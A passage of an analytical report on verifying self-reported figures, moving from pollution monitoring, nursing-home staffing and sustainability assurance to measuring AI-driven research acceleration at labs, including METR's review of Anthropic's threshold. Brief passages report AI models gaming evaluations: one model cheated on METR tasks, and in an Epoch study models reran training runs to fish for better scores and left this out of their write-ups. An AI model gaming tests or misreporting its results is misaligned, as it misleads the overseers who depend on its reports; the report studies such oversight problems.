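The two columns need not match exactly, because a monitor measures the concentration of gas in a chimney, while the satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide in the air around the plant. But if the satellite had picked up the same proportion of the change in both kinds of region, it would have shown a fall of about 33% in the key regions. The sample there was small, but the margin of error only allows for a real fall of up to about 19%.

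One explanation is that plants falsified their readings. Another is that they moved production to unmonitored boilers, in which case every reading could have been accurate. Karplus and colleagues found another suspicious pattern in the key regions, where plants' reported compliance improved substantially after gaps in the data that lasted 19 days on average.

Nearly half of the plants in the key regions still reported breaking the limit two years later, so not every plant was cheating. But the penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for breaking the limit. With such penalties, under Kaplow and Shavell's condition for honest reporting, a plant over the limit would gain by lying even if inspectors caught every false report, unless it also had to pay for the excess pollution.

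### US air quality on monitored and unmonitored days

Accurate readings can mislead if people know when the measurement will happen. The EPA lets many air monitors run only one day in six to save money, and it has published the dates in advance. Counties with too much fine dust or soot in the air face expensive restrictions, so local governments and factories have reason to want clean air on monitored days.

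In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to study the air around pollution monitors that ran one day in six. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on the days in between. The gap rose to more than 7% when a county's recent pollution had been close to the legal limit, and almost disappeared when its air had been good. Zou found no six-day cycle around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared when a one-day-in-six monitor closed.

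Local officials may have helped coordinate these reductions. On monitored days, cities were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less. An AI lab that knew which week an auditor would examine could similarly have its staff review more AI-written code that week.

Later evidence supports Zou's concern but does not fully confirm the result. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) covered 2014 to 2020 and found that pollution was about 9% higher when monitors on a one-day-in-three schedule were off. Its test of one-day-in-six monitors was inconclusive. It also found that pollution was about 4% higher when daily monitors were off. Zou's test would not have detected this because daily monitors have no regular days off; they stop for maintenance or faults, or because an agency chooses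 to turn them off.

In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou looked for deliberate shutdowns by testing whether monitors stopped more often on days when local governments had forecast bad air. They studied more than 1,300 monitors and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. The inspector general's results showed that the gaps could affect legal decisions, since at 18% of the sites with worse air when the monitor was off, allowing for the gap would have changed the area's status from meeting the air standard to failing it. Those results did not indicate wrongdoing at any particular site.

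The inspector general recommended limiting who can see the schedule and regularly screening the monitors against other pollution data. The EPA agreed to both. A random schedule would be harder to exploit, but technicians have to visit many of these monitors to collect filters, and unpredictable visits would cost more.

### Nursing homes and payroll records

Regulators can also replace a self-reported figure with records that a company keeps for another purpose. US nursing homes used to report their staffing levels for a short period around their yearly inspection. Researchers quoted in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019) said that these reports were "rarely audited to ensure accuracy". Since 2017, homes have had to submit daily staffing data from their payroll.

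The researchers compared what 15,399 homes had reported under the old system with their payroll data. About 70% had reported more staff than the payroll data showed, according to McKnight's *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*. A Kaiser Health News analysis, which McKnight's also covered, found an average drop of 12%.

The payroll data show that staffing rose around inspections and returned to normal afterward, so some homes reported an accurate figure for an unusual fortnight. The difference therefore does not mean that 70% of homes lied. Payroll data corrected for the temporary rise because they covered the whole year. They also made false reports harder to sustain, since a home would have to invent shifts for named employees it had not paid.

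The new records let the government enforce rules about individual days, which it could hardly have done with figures that covered two weeks a year. In July 2018 it gave 1,387 of 15,616 homes its lowest staffing rating because they had not consistently had registered nurses on duty or could not prove that they had, according to KFF Health News' *Neglect Unchecked*. Homes could also lose a star if they had no registered nurse on seven or more days in a quarter. *Assessing the Impact of Enforcement and Compliance with Minimum...* compared homes at risk of losing a star with other homes and found that the rule increased both compliance and staffing. Some of the improvement may have come from better record-keeping, because the homes still submit the data themselves.

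*Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* (2026) found that the official measures of staff turnover, which use payroll data, miss a growing number of short-term workers. Like payroll data, a lab's records of computing power or code changes would be hard to fake but might leave out contractors.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Companies that want an outside check on their sustainability reports usually buy assurance, which comes in two levels. According to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), reasonable assurance is equivalent to an audit of a company's accounts, and limited assurance to a less thorough review.

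Suppose a lab reports that AI wrote 80% of its merged code. For limited assurance, an auditor might ask staff how they calculated the figure, compare it with the previous quarter's and look into anything odd. The auditor would state that they had found nothing to suggest the figure was materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor might also recalculate the total from the logs, trace a sample of changes back to whoever wrote them and test the software that credits lines to AI. The auditor would give an opinion that the figure was right in all material respects.

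The chance of finding errors depends heavily on the size of the sample. If the lab has credited 2% of its changes to the wrong author, an auditor who recognises these errors on sight has a 64% chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 50 changes, and a 98% chance in a sample of 200.

ISSA 5000 is an international standard for checking information on any sustainability topic. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes auditing standards used around the world, published it in late 2024. It applies to both levels of assurance, and accounting firms and other assurance providers can use it.

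ISSA 5000 sets out how to audit a report but not what the company should measure. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ Relevant to European Union* (2025) describes it as "framework neutral", so an auditor can use it with any suitable reporting criteria. The EU's sustainability standards qualify because a recognised body developed them through a transparent process. AI labs have no equivalent rules for automation figures. An auditor could confirm that a lab had followed its own published method, but the figure would still not be comparable with another lab's. An auditor could also approve a correct figure of 80% for merged code without asking why the lab had left out its research tasks.

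### Do assured sustainability reports contain fewer errors?

Researchers can rarely count the errors in a sustainability report, so many of them study restatements, in which a company corrects or recalculates a figure it published earlier. *Choice of assurance provider and impact on quality of sustainability reporting* (Bentley-Goode, Simnett and colleagues, 2025) used data from 32 countries and found that companies that hired accounting firms to check their reports changed their metrics more often and corrected more past errors than companies that hired other assurers.

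A company restates a figure only if it made an error and later found it, so restatements are ambiguous evidence of reliability. Suppose two companies each publish ten wrong figures. One hires a thorough auditor, who finds six, while the other has no auditor and notices only one. The first company issues six corrections and looks less reliable, although its figures are now more accurate. The extra corrections at companies that use accounting firms probably reflect better checking, but they don't show that those companies' new reports contain fewer errors.

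Assurers may also benefit from finding mistakes. *Creating Legitimacy for Sustainability Assurance Practices* (Michelon, Patten and Romi, 2019) examined whether assurance providers use restatements to show that companies need their services. Vague reporting standards make restatements easier to justify, because an assurer can recommend a new method without showing that the old one was wrong. Improvements in a company's own systems can also lead to restatements. *Restatement of CSR Reports* concluded that such improvements were a more likely cause than intentional bias, though it found more restatements at companies under pressure to perform well.

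Tan's *Assuring Sustainability* found that among companies with a high environmental impact, those that bought assurance later had lower carbon emissions and broke fewer environmental rules. This is encouraging, but companies choose whether to buy assurance, and well-run ones may be more likely to buy it.

That choice can have a large effect. Suppose 50 careful companies make two errors each in their reports and 50 careless ones make six. If 40 of the careful companies and 10 of the careless ones buy assurance, assured reports contain 2.8 errors on average and the others 5.2. Assured reports have just over half as many errors even if the auditors correct nothing. Researchers can adjust for size, industry and profits, but not easily for how careful a company is. Duflo and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly choosing which plants got the new kind of audit.

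The evidence least favourable to assurance is Boiral's finding that mining and energy companies' reports, most of them assured, left out more than half of the known damaging events. But Boiral did not compare them with similar unassured reports, so the study cannot show that assurance had no effect.

### Conditions under which checking worked

Independence from the company being measured did not remove every conflict of interest. Factories did not choose or pay for the US air monitors, but the state and local agencies that ran them also stood to lose if the air failed the standard. A government office that wants its country's labs to grow quickly might have a similar conflict when it checks their automation figures.

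Some improvements did not require a change in who paid. Nursing homes continued to submit their own staffing data, and the figures became more realistic because the government required daily records that it could audit. This may be the cheapest reform where good records already exist. When someone has to take a new measurement or make a judgement, as in Gujarat, it matters more who chooses and pays that person.

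A second source of data deters cheating only if the company expects someone to use it. Satellites were already measuring pollution when Chinese plants reported implausible reductions and when US pollution fell on monitored days, but the gaps became known only when researchers compared the records. In Gujarat, auditors knew that engineers would repeat one reading in five and that the regulator would use the results to judge the auditors' work.

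Outside sources are scarcer for AI labs. A cloud company's bills could confirm how much computing power a lab had rented, but not whether a person or an AI system chose its next experiment. To check figures on automation, whoever repeats the measurement would probably need access to the lab's own records and staff.

Random assignment would also need adjustment. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where understanding a client takes a lot of work, as it surely would at an AI lab. They add that auditors' concern for their reputations may help when there are only a few large audit firms, but that recent US history suggests this is not enough without public oversight.

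## Staff estimates of AI speed-up compared with measurements

Some automation figures rest only on what staff say. Kwa notes that in a March 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, the median respondent said AI had raised their output fourfold. Redwood Research finds this number hard to interpret. Taken literally, it means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour. A regulator cannot check such an estimate against payroll or logs, because there is no record of how long the same work would have taken without AI. Experiments can estimate that, and the best-known one found that people judged their own speed-up badly.

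### The 2025 trial

In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly selected the tasks on which they could use AI. The two sets of tasks should therefore have been about equally hard, so any large difference in the time they took would be due to AI.

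The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by about 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%, as restated in METR, 2026).

The slowdown finding is now out of date, since it came from a small group of developers using the tools of early 2025. Kwa attributes part of the developers' misjudgement to inexperience with AI, which Anthropic's staff don't share. But these were skilled people estimating work they had just finished, and on average they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Lab staff may estimate more accurately, but a regulator should want evidence of that before relying on their answers.

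### Why METR could not repeat it

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Trial and participants | Change in time per task when developers could use AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

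Both later estimates suggest a speed-up, but neither rules out a small slowdown. METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speed-up. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20.

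Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each. Over all ten tasks, AI saves 26% of the time (74 hours instead of 100). If the developer leaves the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 10%.

Random assignment can't correct for developers' choice of which tasks to submit, because METR could assign only the tasks it received. Some developers also abandoned tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how long the first task had taken.

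METR has not settled on a single replacement. It is considering shorter and better-paid trials, trials with fixed tasks, and trials in which each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. The last design would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but would make it even harder to recruit those who depend on AI. METR also plans to use surveys, tests of the models, and records of how people work with AI.

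METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions that seven of its technical staff ran in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared that with the time staff actually spent. By this measure, AI made the assisted tasks about 1.5 to 13 times as fast. METR's *Notes* presents the method as a way to find an upper limit on productivity gains. The method covers only work that people chose to give to the agent, which is probably the work it does best. A regulator could ask a lab to run the same analysis on its own transcripts, but a range this wide would not show whether the lab had crossed a threshold.

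A lab could also run a comparison that METR could not, by giving each new model to half its teams a few weeks before the others. Nobody would have to work without AI, so staff would have little reason to avoid the experiment. The comparison would measure only the new model's speed-up over the old one, but the lab could multiply the results for successive models. If three models in a row each made work 1.3 times as fast as the one before, together they would make it about 2.2 times as fast. The lab would still need a good measure of output, and teams that share code might pass some of the benefit to each other.

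### What a survey can show

METR surveyed technical workers about how much AI had raised the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR has some doubts about the size of these numbers. Its staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined, perhaps because they remembered the trial. An early look at respondents' public work also suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

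Surveys can still reveal a trend if people exaggerate by the same proportion each time. If every answer was 30% too high, the true values would be 1.0 in 2025 and 1.54 in 2026, which is still a 54% increase. However, the respondents gave both answers in 2026 and may not remember 2025 well. Labs could get better data by asking the same staff the same question every quarter. Even then, the error might change as people get used to AI or hear about studies like METR's, so a survey could justify an inquiry but little more.

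### The survey in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) judged the risk of catastrophe from automated research and development to be "very low". Anthropic considered Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, far from able to automate all of that work. Its evidence included a survey of how staff used the model.

In its review, released in May, METR criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

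Suppose a lab asks 15 people whether a model could replace a junior researcher. Fourteen say no and one leaves the question blank, but the lab reports that all 15 said no. The blank may have come from the only person with doubts. The small sample is a bigger problem than the miscount. Even if the 14 were a random sample of staff, up to about 19% of their colleagues could disagree with them, at the usual 95% confidence level. A yes-or-no question also doesn't show how close the model is, because someone who thinks it could do 80% of the job has to answer no.

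METR also criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking that AI might speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning.

METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. It accepted the rating because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key domain. The absence of such reports is evidence only when outsiders can use the model, so a regulator could not rely on it when assessing a model that a lab keeps for its own research.

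Staff surveys can also give very different figures depending on how a lab summarises them. Anthropic reported that staff estimates of the productivity gain from Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. In the same month, Amodei said in a podcast interview that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15–20%. Part of the difference is that Amodei was probably describing the company's overall progress, which speeds up less than its staff do. Under Redwood Research's formula, with computing power fixed, staff who work twice as fast make research about 1.46 times as fast. Overall progress becomes about 1.3 times as fast, because perhaps a third of it comes from larger training runs. A regulator that asks for survey results should therefore ask for the exact question and every answer, with names removed.

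### What eight times as much code implies

Another approach is to work out the speed-up from what staff produce. Kwa's estimate of 2.8, based on the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic, comes from a standard economic formula:

research output = *C*^*β* × *N*^(1 − *β*)

Here *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of other work, such as planning and writing, and *β* is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^*β*.

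Kwa set *β* at one half because that was roughly the median of the values people suggested when asked. The speed-up depends heavily on this choice. It is 1.9 if coding used to take 30% of researchers' time and 4.3 if it took 70%. It exceeds two only if coding took more than a third of their time, because eight is two cubed.

The result depends much less on how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. The table shows three of the values Kwa tried, with *β* fixed at one half.

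| Elasticity of substitution | How much faster AI makes coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code is a poor substitute) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (the formula above) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 (code is a good substitute) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, that work limits researchers' progress, so they spend more of their time on it. To write eight times as much code in about a third of their previous coding time, they must be coding 23 times as fast. When code is a good substitute, they code nearly all day, so a much smaller gain per hour produces the same amount of code. The overall speed-up is close to 2.8 in both cases. A lab could find out which row describes it by recording how much time its researchers now spend coding.

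All of this assumes that the new code is as useful as the old. Kwa also modelled the likely case that AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function (a central estimate from METR's first trial), the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and the speed-up falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. Code per person was already 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and it then rose to 5.8 times and later to 8 times, although the newer models didn't seem much wordier.

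The main sceptical argument is that much of the new code has little value. Before Kwa's note, Redwood Research argued that even if AI wrote 90% of engineers' code, their productivity would probably less than double, because AI lets people "cheaply generate lots of very low value code". One reader replied that developers at good companies are still responsible for the quality of what they merge, but well-written code can still contribute little. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check.

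Kwa thinks the true speed-up is probably about 2.5, but others at METR disagree. One of them, Nate Rush, suggested that if AI-written code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, which the simple formula converts to a speed-up of about 1.6. An auditor with access to the code could narrow the range between 1.6 and 2.8 by randomly sampling code from before and after the increase, removing lines that do nothing, and checking how much of the rest was still in use three months later.

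### Tests that are running out of hard tasks

Outsiders can also test the models without relying on a lab's staff or logs. METR usually defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes half the time. The measure depends on having tasks that the best models often fail, and by early 2026 METR had few left. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded task set as "nearly saturated".

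Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. METR could therefore say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on the tasks.

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

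These tasks are closer to the decisions that people still make in AI research, but they are harder to grade. A computer can check in seconds whether a program works, but an expert has to read a proposed test to judge it, and another expert may disagree. A regulator that used such tasks would need several graders who did not know whether a person or a model had done the work.

Even on tasks with clear answers, the trend in time horizons is more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of 20 hours could then really be anything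 from about 9 to 46 hours. A threshold at 20 hours would therefore be hard to defend, while a rule based on the doubling time would have better support.

But equal increases on the scale don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

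### From test scores to real work

Good test results can also overstate how useful a model is in practice. METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on Epoch AI's capability index, so a regulator that relied on the index alone would have missed this difference.

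The gap looks even larger in figures from inside the labs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The estimates extrapolated from public benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam converted index scores into task lengths and each lab used its own criteria for success. Staff may also give agents some tasks that nobody could complete. But the difference is so large that a regulator shouldn't use a benchmark score to estimate how much of a lab's research AI can do.

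### Inventing a method and choosing experiments

Epoch AI tested whether a model can carry out an entire research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Each model had to invent a new way to improve an already trained model. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

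On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gains, but it made training much slower. Adjusted for the slowdown, the figure was 15%. Sol also seemed to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models nevertheless overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would produce a good score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A lab that uses AI to grade how much of its research is done by AI, as Anthropic did for its task index, should therefore have people check a sample of the grades.

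Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, failed to match the human invention even though it was probably in their training data. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. For a regulator, this is good evidence that the models tested could not reliably do research without people. But it covers only one invention and provides little information about how much such a model speeds up a researcher who uses it as an assistant.

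Models have done much better at a narrower part of research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. Models' efficiency on the test had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

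Staff surveys could easily miss this kind of gain, because better experiments save computing power even if nobody works faster. By Redwood Research's formula, a lab that got 2.3 times as much out of its computing power would do research about 1.45 times as fast, with no change in staff speed. The gain would probably be smaller in a real lab, whose researchers may know their problems much better than experts recruited for a test. A regulator could use *TasteVal* as an early sign that AI is taking over research decisions, and then ask the lab how often its staff follow a model's choice of experiment.

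An outside test also cannot show how many copies of a model a lab runs, how much computing power it gives them, or how it uses unreleased models. For its October 2026 estimate of acceleration at Anthropic, METR needed access to the company's non-public evidence.

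## One case examined from inside: Anthropic's acceleration threshold

From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal records to find out how much faster the company's models were improving. Anthropic had already set an acceleration threshold in its own policy, and it said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. A regulator applying a trigger would face much the same situation, with an outside team trying to check a lab's own figure against a set threshold.

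### The threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains the company's own rules for managing the dangers of more capable models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold in the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic calls it "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and it has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects its overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to AI research.
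- AI's automation of that research is a plausible cause, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

The October 2024 version of the policy used a different baseline, the average rate of progress from early 2018 to early 2024. The threshold was two years of progress at that rate within a single year. Anthropic measured progress in "effective" training compute, which combines computing power with gains from better algorithms. It put the average at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was roughly a thousandfold increase in one year.

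The older test gave outsiders a period and a number. The newer one improves on it by excluding acceleration that comes from buying more chips, but somebody has to decide when AI began to contribute "much" and which earlier stretch counts as sustained. Suppose a lab's capability index rose by an average of 10 points a year before AI helped, by 14 a year during its best stretch, and by 22 this year. This year's rate is 2.2 times the average but only 1.6 times the fastest, so the lab has crossed a threshold of two only if the average is the baseline.

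The consequences of crossing the threshold are less definite. METR calls it an early-warning threshold, and crossing it does not automatically stop Anthropic from training or releasing models. How far Anthropic would hold back depends partly on its competitors. If a strong rival had worse safeguards and Anthropic had no significant lead, Anthropic would probably carry on as long as it thought its own safeguards compared well. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy, and the July text was already version 3.4. The nearest equivalent for a regulator would be a threshold that opens an inquiry.

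### Two versions of the August report

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which ran to 186 pages and covered February to July. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Its argument therefore depended more on estimates of pace.

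The public report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

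METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. At that rate, a year brings as much progress as 23.6 months did before, compared with 24 months for a full doubling. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic could honestly have written both versions. If it thought there was a 40% chance that the true figure exceeded two, then "not yet" was its best guess and "plausible" described its doubt. Leaving the doubt out of the public version was mildly selective reporting, and it mattered because the figure was so close to the threshold. In a companion review of the report's section on automated research, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Chan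 and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

Anthropic's public statement may also have used a slightly different comparison from the one in its policy. According to the summary in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The policy instead compares the current rate of progress with the past rate. Suppose progress would have slowed to 0.8 times its old rate without AI, because the easy improvements had run out, but is actually 1.8 times the old rate. AI has then made progress 2.25 times as fast as it would otherwise be, but the lab is still below a threshold of twice its past rate. If a rule specifies only "twice as fast", the lab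 can choose which comparison to use.

In the same document, Anthropic did reveal a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it had no duty to disclose, according to Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. He added the condition that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst, which someone reading only the public version could not have verified.

METR's correction came 12 weeks after the public report. If models were improving at twice the old pace, Anthropic made as much progress in those 12 weeks as it previously would have made in more than five months. During that time, the public had only the August wording.

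### Eleven weeks of access

METR's team worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, which amounts to a little over half a year of one person's work.

The data covered benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI inside the company. METR also saw forecasts of how a future model would perform and measurements from two stages of training: pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and reinforcement learning. Chan and Huamani quote METR as calling this access "unprecedented".

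One of the most useful facts was the date each model became available to most employees, because the pace of improvement can look quite different on internal and public timelines. Suppose a lab's staff start using one model in March and the next in May, but customers get the first in July and the second is never sold. Outsiders would record one advance, in July. Someone with the internal dates would record two, both earlier, and would know which model had helped build the next.

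METR's access was limited. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR worked only from records and interviews. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor was given the chance. METR could check Anthropic's calculations and question staff about them, but it might have missed a mistake in how Anthropic ran a benchmark. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between improving capabilities and safety work, before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

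METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens (use of its models), which METR spent mostly on analysing the data. METR reported two possible influences on its judgement. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Auditors in Gujarat depended on factories for fees. Removing the fee does not make an assessor fully independent, because it can still depend on labs for access, as METR does.

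### How the index estimate works

METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. The notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that it combines about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In a common form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

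score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's capability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The method can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models link the tests.

It works less well once benchmarks become too easy. With *a* set at 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, one four units above scores 98.2%, and one six units above scores 99.8%. The last two differ as much in capability as the first two, but a few badly written questions could hide the difference. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way.

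To measure acceleration, an analyst plots each model's index score against its date and fits a line with one bend. The acceleration is the slope after the bend divided by the slope before it. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. When METR changed such assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

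The assumption about difficulty matters because an index has no natural unit. Suppose a lab's score rose by 10 points in one year and 19 in the next, an acceleration of 1.9. The newer points come from harder tasks. If each represents 0.6 times as much progress as an earlier point, the second year's gain equals 11.4 of the old points and the acceleration is about 1.1. If each represents 1.5 times as much, the gain equals 28.5 old points and the acceleration is nearly 2.9. The lab could not determine which scale is right by keeping better records.

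The estimate also depends on which models are included. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. An unusually slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 would also have exaggerated the change.

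By contrast, adding newer, unreleased models raised the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) recalls that it rose to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in the documentation for one of Anthropic's Haiku models. He accepts that someone who saw only the public models could have argued for a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The later internal models make a lasting change more plausible. Their absence from Epoch AI's public index might partly explain why it showed no recent speed-up in August, although the two indexes also use different benchmarks and their scores are not directly comparable.

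METR considered both the index and evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

### How much of the increase came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It said much less publicly about how it divided the acceleration between AI and other causes. It judged that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. METR presented this as a guess with substantial uncertainty.

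Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the share either. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments when coding a single idea took a day or two, and that they now tested many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up, though both could be right about their own teams.

Even if the 80% is correct, whether it satisfies a rule depends on the rule's wording. Suppose models now improve at exactly twice the old rate. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, it would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate on its own. A rule that required AI alone to double the pace would not yet apply. Anthropic's policy requires only that AI's automation of research be a plausible cause of the doubling, which is a much easier condition to meet.

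Staff estimates were far higher than METR's. In informal Slack polls, employees voting with emoji said that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People who like the new model may be more likely to vote, and colleagues can see the results.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, thinks a number of this size fits METR's conclusion surprisingly well. Her argument works backwards from a doubling of overall progress:

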